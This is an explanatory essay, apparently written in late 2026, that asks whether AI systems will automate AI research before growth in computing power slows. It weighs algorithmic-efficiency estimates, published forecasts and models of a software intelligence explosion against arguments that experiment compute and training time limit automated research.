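# Whether AI research will be automated before growth in computing power slows

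## Compute, algorithms and researchers as the inputs to AI progress

Modern AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers have made them more capable mainly by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding methods that get more out of each unit of it. Human researchers find those methods, and they also need compute to test them. For more than a decade, the compute used for the largest systems has multiplied every year. Many analysts expect that pace to end around 2030 because chips, electricity and money are hard to obtain on the necessary scale. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do parts of the research. If they come to do all of it, progress might continue without such growth in compute, or it might still depend on it.

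### Training, inference and experiments

A developer trains a network by repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its numbers slightly to reduce those errors. A language model first learns to predict what comes next in ordinary text. Researchers track this stage, called pretraining, by the model's "loss", which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Nearly all the work in both stages consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and specialised chips can do a great many of these operations at once. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group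 that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes chips. Every answer requires a new pass through the network's numbers, and a long task requires many passes. Over a model's lifetime, inference will probably use about as much compute as training did, according to *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's 2025 study of how far current trends can continue. Most inference serves customers, but a company can also use inference compute for research that it used to pay people to do.

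Experiments are the least visible use of compute. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher typically trains one model with the change and another without it, often at a small fraction of full size, and compares them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and that compute is useful only if they have ideas worth testing. "R&D compute" means all the compute a company uses for development, which consists of experiments, final training runs and models working as researchers, but not inference for customers.

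### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of this requirement, so efficiency triples when the requirement falls to a third. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text that other models wrote.

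A company can calculate its gain in algorithmic efficiency by comparing two generations of its models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It knows from experiments at several sizes how performance rises with compute under the 2025 methods, and calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Efficiency has therefore risen about 3.3 times. Combined with the threefold increase in compute, this makes the new model as good as one trained with the old methods and ten times the 2025 compute.

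That tenfold figure is the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency,

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times. In powers of ten that is 0.65 plus 0.48, or 1.13 a year, and effective compute grows 13.5 times. If efficiency grows 10 times a year instead, the sum is 1.65 and effective compute grows 45 times. Algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in the slower case and about 60% in the faster one. Faster growth in efficiency can thus make up for slower growth in training compute, provided that efficiency does not itself depend on compute, and much of the dispute turns on that proviso.

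### A scale for capability

All of this requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. A single test works poorly because models soon score close to full marks on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, or benchmarks, on one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds that difficulty. The paper estimates these numbers from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. In September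 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, and newer models have since passed it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has an internal version called the AECI.

The index combines many skills into one number, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful at work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

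### How fast the inputs have grown

Of the three inputs, training compute has grown the most steadily. *AI in 2030* estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year since 2010. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates a factor of about 5 per year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

The supply of chips has grown more slowly. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes 2023, an exceptional year after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. By October 2026 Epoch AI had found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024 on. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations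 of Nvidia chips. I think 2.5 is therefore a better starting point than 3.3 for a forecast made in late 2026.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a time because each uses only a small share of it. *AI in 2030* estimates that a run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it lasts. The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Neither the share used by a single run nor the share held by the leading developers can keep growing indefinitely.

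Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much less certain. The most cited figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which found that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining fell by a factor of 3 each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found the same central value using later data. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 6 a year from the capability scale. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gave a much higher estimate.

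| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a fixed capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | |

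The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 paper leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that follows pretraining, and its data end before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. MIRI's figure includes those later stages, but it tracks how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Such a developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, which is known as distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation is little help in surpassing the best existing model, so MIRI's figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

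Sparse data explain much of the rest. Developers seldom disclose training compute, so the statistics rely on a few models whose compute is public. Ho and colleagues first had to establish how much capability increases with compute when methods stay the same, and they could do so for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series. The Llama 2 data implied that efficiency grew 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 data implied 20-fold, a difference they could not explain. Some improvements also help more in larger training runs, so any single yearly figure is an approximation.

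The paper's central estimate fits the longer trend in compute. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, of which better methods alone would have added about 0.3 at fixed training compute. The remaining 0.25 is almost exactly what the paper's formula predicts from training compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

Recent evidence from one developer favours the upper half of the range from 3 to 10. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These models are more capable than Grok 4 but took less than a fifth of its estimated training compute. But Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so some of this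 gap may already have existed in 2025.

### Researchers and the feedback loop

Efficiency rises because people work on it, and AI can now share that work. Cunningham and colleagues model the result as a loop. Human labour, AI capabilities, experiment compute and inference compute together produce algorithmic improvements. The improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, efficiency combines with training compute and data to produce more capable AI, and the more capable AI goes back to work on algorithms. They speak of a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or hardware. In their basic model the condition is

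$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which researchers add to it, and C the capability of AI. Each ε is an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The term on the left captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, which usually get harder to find. The product gives the strength of the loop through AI, meaning how much capability speeds up discovery, times how much efficiency adds to capability. If the sum is below one, each round of improvement yields a smaller proportional gain than the last and growth tails off.

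Many writers summarize how research effort improves algorithms with a single number, r, called the returns to research. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 1, doubling all the research effort so far doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency allows roughly twice the research effort. In the simplest models, progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

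Those models leave out the possibility that researchers run short of compute for experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between researchers and experiment compute is below one, a company with a fixed stock of chips can raise its research output only up to a limit by adding researchers. If it is one or higher, there is no limit, but each further gain may take many more researchers.

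### From partial to full automation

AI had already automated part of this work by late 2026. Automation is partial as long as AI does some research tasks and humans are still needed for others. The resulting labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. With an uplift of 2, 100 people do the work of 200. Overall progress speeds up by less than the uplift if experiments don't also become faster or more plentiful. Development can still speed up markedly while automation is partial. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an independent group's analysis, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

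Full research automation is the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers at least as well and as cheaply. The definition includes cost because a model that matched a good researcher but needed a building full of chips would change little. Cunningham and colleagues use nearly the same test, and add that a company might pass it and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

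Forecasters often divide the automation of AI research into milestones. An automated coder can take over a company's programming, while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. An automated researcher also chooses the experiments and interprets the results, and once it is cheap enough, it amounts to full research automation. Another milestone is an AI that builds its successor without human help, from first idea to finished model. Forecasts for these milestones can be years apart, so a date for "automated AI research" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which milestone it refers to.

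### Which comes first, and whether the order matters

Full automation of AI research may come before or after a compute slowdown, which is a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate of AI computing power. After a slowdown, developers would still have all their chips and would keep buying more, so automation could still arrive, only later. If automation comes first, automated researchers may find ways to need less compute, or they may have to wait for compute to run the same experiments as their human predecessors. The question is therefore both which event will come first and whether the order makes much difference.

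Some researchers expect automation to come first and to raise algorithmic efficiency so quickly that limits on compute matter much less. Others accept that AI may soon do the research but think that the need to run experiments and training will keep progress close to the pace of compute growth. A third group expects compute growth to slow before AI can do all of the research, and expects the slowdown to delay automation further. This could happen if algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, as it does in a model by Whitfill and colleagues, because a slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too. However, the model rules out by assumption the acceleration through software alone that the first group expects.

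## The case that automation comes first and loosens the compute limit

People who hold this position generally accept that growth in computing power will slow. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow, and progress to slow with it, before counting any effect of automation. The argument is that automation will arrive while compute is still growing fast, and will then do what additional hardware used to do:

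1. Developers are still multiplying their compute every year and can probably continue until about 2030.
2. That growth, together with better methods, will produce models that can do all the work of AI researchers within a few years.
3. A company can run many fast copies of such a model, so research effort multiplies and algorithmic efficiency rises much faster than before.
4. The faster gains in efficiency keep effective compute growing when hardware growth later fails.

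### From current trends to automated research

In a rough calculation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) supposes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is about 20 times the estimate for Grok 4, an increase that takes less than two years if training compute grows fivefold a year. Nobody knows whether 10²⁸ is the right figure, but if it is, the necessary training run would come well before 2030.

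Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relies most on the claim that present trends lead to automated research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) gives a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports his 30% figure for 2027.

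His evidence is a collection of benchmarks, and scores on most of them rose steeply. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training code for a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The models did worse than human experts at improving small language models through further training. The versions they produced scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the experts' versions.

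Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research because he thinks models cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but he doubts that they need to. He thinks the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, repair it and enlarge it again. An uncreative AI could do this too, though progress would be slower than with new insights. He expects models to become creative enough to replace human researchers only if scaling trends continue, so this part of his forecast depends on compute growth lasting until then.

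Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, takes his evidence from mathematics. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) now predicts it by 2030, and predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel points out that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The AI did this without being good at asking deep questions or founding new fields, which the philosopher Toby Ord regards as much of what mathematicians do. Patel replies that AI companies have little need for that kind of theoretical work. They want training recipes that work, and AI may find many of them by working persistently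 on well-defined problems.

He is probably right about what AI companies want. However, a computer can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a training recipe requires training a model with it. The example from mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI can produce good research ideas than that it can test them quickly.

### Evidence that the loop has started

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, relies most on the claim that AI is already accelerating its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from her colleagues' finding that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled in a year. She took no part in their investigation. She tries to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it accounts for that doubling.

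If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. In the earlier example, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, for a total of 1.65 orders of magnitude a year. To double that to 3.3, efficiency has to contribute 2.65 instead of 1, which is about 2.7 times its former rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

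Researchers also need experiments, and AI has not multiplied those as much. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, with research output proportional to the square root of each. Labour then has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the requirement to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving ones that take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. A team ten times as large would achieve less, because people who work in parallel get in each other's way.

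On what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year of November 2026 if the acceleration compounds. Her formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so additional labour can keep making up for scarce experiments. With a lower elasticity, the same speedup would already have required even more labour, and further gains would be harder to get.

### Progress on fixed hardware

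Forethought, a research organization, has made the most detailed case that better software can replace hardware growth. "Software" here means every source of AI progress except additional compute, including algorithms, data and the tools around a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, considers a company whose AI does all the research on a constant stock of chips. If r, the returns to research, is above 1, as they think likely, progress speeds up even without more chips. Hardware limits would then be "irrelevant" to whether AI becomes extremely powerful very quickly. They recognize that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and that each new generation of models may take months to train. But they argue that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs also need less compute, so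 both can become progressively faster.

Davidson and Houlden took up the size of the effect in August 2025. Davidson and Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that, once AI fully automates AI research, more than three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into less than one year. For more than ten years of progress in one year, their figure was about 20%. Neither forecast concerns when full automation will come. In their model

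$$\dot S = a\,R^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta},\qquad R=(bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha},\qquad L=dS,$$

S is the level of software and Ṡ is its rate of improvement. Research input R combines the labour of AI researchers, L, with experiment compute, C, which stays constant. Labour grows in proportion to S because better software amounts to more or better AI researchers. The exponent λ reflects how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, β reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α reflects how much labour matters relative to experiments. The constants a, b, c and d fit the model to recent growth rates.

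With C fixed, each doubling of software takes 2 to the power (β − λα) times as long as the one before. The paper's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so the factor is about 0.97 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. This gentle acceleration eventually reverses because the paper also assumes an upper limit on software quality, somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point.

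Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. With their central values, this makes software improve about 15 times as fast. Answers from five AI researchers in a survey imply a speed-up of about 10 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

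The headline probabilities follow that range closely. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Their range gives a 60% chance that the initial jump is larger than that. Making ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the range gives about a 17% chance of a jump that large. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on the size of the initial jump, which they had to set by judgment, and less on whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

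The model assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed after automation. This is harsher than a compute slowdown, in which the stock would still grow, and any such growth would add to the progress Davidson and Houlden forecast. But the model also assumes that the company already has enough chips to train the automated researchers and run them in large numbers, and that it never pauses for safety checks or for its staff to catch up. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at one, as Cotra does.

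### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply in November 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. The group then estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

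In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

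They estimate July or September 2027 if models' ability to choose good experiments keeps improving at its recent pace. An estimate based on the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic gives late 2027, and one based on the labour uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these calculations includes further speedup from automation. The group's full model does, and its median is February 2027 across runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup. The dates are later when the runs must also match a smaller speedup in May.

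The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely largely on data from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. I think the evidence supports automation in the late 2020s better than in 2027 specifically.

The record of past forecasts supports a similar reading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%.

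OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has not published a probability of meeting that target. The system would work under human supervision, so it might fall short of full research automation.

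Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
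|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May | AI that could build its successor without humans | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September | Automated researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Cotra | November | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel | November | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
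| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

These dates leave some room for error. OpenAI could miss its target by more than a year and a half and still have an automated researcher before 2030. Other experts expect a much longer wait. AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Yet Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50%.

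### What the position must show

Automation will come first only if the compute available before growth slows is enough to train models that can choose and interpret experiments as well as write code. Companies must also be able to run enough of these models while serving customers and training new models. AI must account for most of the speedup at Anthropic, and the speedup must continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

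Even if automation arrives before growth in computing power slows, it will loosen the compute limit only if automated researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute. That requires either that labour can replace experiments or that small experiments reliably show what works in large models. Efficiency must then grow fast enough to offset the lost growth in hardware, and keep doing so for years, even as discoveries get harder. If full automation arrives later than these forecasters expect, the case also depends on partial automation sustaining progress and investment in compute until then.

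## The case that automated research stays limited by compute

Even if AI soon does all the work of AI researchers, it will still need computing power to run experiments. A company that replaced each researcher with a hundred faster AI researchers would have the same chips to test their ideas on. If the field advances mainly by trial and error, progress will then depend on how many experiments the chips can run, and slower growth in computing power will slow research as well as training.

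### Testing ideas on scarce chips

In the Epoch AI survey *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that measuring research effort by the number of researchers may miss the contribution of growing compute for experiments.

That omission can reverse a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company doubles its researchers each year, quadruples its experiment compute and quadruples its algorithmic efficiency. If all the efficiency gains are attributed to the researchers, r is 2, and software progress should speed up after full automation. If labour and experiments get equal weight, as Cotra gives them, research effort grows by the square root of 2 × 4, or about 2.8 times a year, and r is only 1.33. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the labour but adds no experiments. Effort then rises 1.4-fold, which improves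 efficiency by a further 1.6 times, less than the doubling that preceded it. Each round gains less than the one before, so progress slows.

Eth and Davidson of Forethought would answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. In the example, if doubling efficiency allows twice as many useful experiments, effort doubles too, the next gain is 2.5-fold and progress accelerates. A company with the same history can therefore end up on either path, depending on how the compute needed for a useful experiment changes.

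OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Events there in August 2026 suggest that its researchers have plenty of uses for spare chips. After the company put security restrictions on its Astra model, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. If they had run out of experiments worth trying, more of those chips would have sat idle. It is unclear how much the additional experiments taught them, though, and a researcher with better judgment might have learned as much from fewer.

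A company could test whether compute limits automated research by giving some research teams more AI workers and the same chips, and others more chips and the same AI workers. It could then compare how many of each group's improvements still work in a full-size model, and how large they are. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a general case for settling the matter by experiment, because experts disagree so widely about the feedback loop.

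### Experiments that grow with the frontier

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run "larger and larger experiments and wait for their outcomes".

A developer wants methods for its next large model, and a result from a tiny model may not carry over. Suppose a convincing test takes 1% of the compute of the planned training run. A company that multiplies both its training compute and its experiment compute by 4.5 can run the same number of tests as the year before, each 4.5 times as large. If it also has ten times as many researchers, each researcher can run a tenth as many tests.

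This argument is strongest while hardware is growing fast. If training runs stop getting larger, tests at 1% of their size stop growing too, and a fixed stock of chips can run a constant number of these tests. Automated researchers would then have to learn more from each test. Genewein and colleagues think this might happen, because more capable AI could propose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments to find a good one. They also expect waiting to matter less for digital experiments than for physical ones.

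Whether a shortage of chips would limit automated research depends on how often improvements found in small models also work in large ones. The shortage would matter little if automated researchers regularly found improvements in models a thousandth of full size and nearly all of them held up. But if the most important improvements appeared only near full size, as some have in the past, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

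### Hardware and software improving at similar rates

Besiroglu also observes that software and hardware have improved at very similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and in other kinds of software too. There is no obvious reason for the rates to match if better algorithms come mainly from clever people, but there is if they come from experiments, since more computing power allows more experiments. In that case, software progress would slow soon after hardware progress did, however many researchers a company had.

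How good the match is depends on what one counts as hardware growth. The DeepMind report gives these yearly rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | Six decades |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5× | Past decade |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4× | Past decade |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | Past decade |

Efficiency has grown at nearly the same rate as the compute that developers used, but much faster than chips improved per dollar. Most of the growth in compute came from spending, so one reply to Besiroglu is that both trends follow investment, because companies bought more chips and hired more people to improve the algorithms as AI attracted more money. The match between the two rates is also loose, since under Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, software has far outpaced training compute.

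These explanations are hard to tell apart statistically, for a reason given in Besiroglu's own paper with Erdil and Ho. When an input and a result both grow exponentially, the data show the ratio of their growth rates and very little else. The paper examines US productivity from 1948 to 2014, which has a correlation of 0.974 with the number of researchers. The 67 yearly figures were worth only about three for separating how much additional researchers help from how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and his colleagues concluded that the figures were only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. Dividing the credit for better algorithms between researchers and chips is at least as hard, because both have grown as algorithms have improved.

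The two explanations can be tested against each other only when labour and compute grow at different rates. A slowdown in compute growth would create that difference, but too late to help forecast the slowdown's effects. Automation may create it sooner. Until June 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) worked fewer hours in OpenAI's research organization than its human staff did. By mid-August, they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If research labour drives software progress, a change of that size should eventually produce much faster gains in efficiency without a matching rise in compute.

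METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This is early evidence against the idea that software progress simply tracks the growth of training runs. It is weaker evidence against the idea that progress depends on experiments, because a company can expand its experiment compute without enlarging its training runs, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to R&D compute.

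### The calendar time of training runs

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its models to train. Suppose it releases a new model every six months, after three months of research and three of training. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would reduce the interval to 3.3 months. Infinitely fast researchers would reduce it to three months, so development could at most double in speed.

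More efficient methods shorten training, as Eth and Davidson point out, but a company can't use the same gain twice. If efficiency doubles, it can train the model it had planned in half the time, or a better one in the time originally planned. To release better models at shorter intervals, it needs gains large enough to do both. It can also save time by improving an existing model with more reinforcement learning instead of starting again, and its researchers can prepare the next model while the current one trains.

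In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) analyzes how such delays affect growth in theory, calling the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". Some economic models of automated research predict growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, so any lower limit on it, even a few days, rules out that kind of growth. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite.

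Making up for lost hardware growth requires far less than either. A company that doubled its efficiency every three months on a fixed stock of chips would gain 16-fold a year, without the generation time ever having to fall. Tripling efficiency and multiplying training compute by 4.5 each year would gain it 13.5-fold. The calendar-time argument is therefore a good one against forecasts of a sudden leap to extreme intelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that progress must slow with hardware.

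If AI takes over more of the research but the time between new models stops shrinking, and training takes up a growing share of it, then waiting for training runs has become the constraint. Shorter training runs that still produce equally large improvements would support Eth and Davidson's view.

### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) makes a detailed case against a runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that even if AI did all of the research, this loop of self-improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Compute is only part of his argument. He also holds that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, that ideas become harder to find, and that keeping up the pace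 takes exponentially more resources.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, but so could agents spending most of their tokens on other work, such as writing code and finding faults, or wasting many of them. The count also ignores the size and quality of the experiments, either of which may have increased. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know whether experiments that were ready to run had to wait for chips, or whether chips sat idle until code was finished.

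Naam also doubts that real automation is as close as the benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies with the lengths others have estimated from the models' ECI scores. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from benchmark trends, but it has little bearing on what happens after full automation.

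In September he also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's finding about Anthropic, which appeared in November, weakens that point. However, according to Smith, an economist who publishes Naam's essays on his blog, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that although progress had sped up, each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

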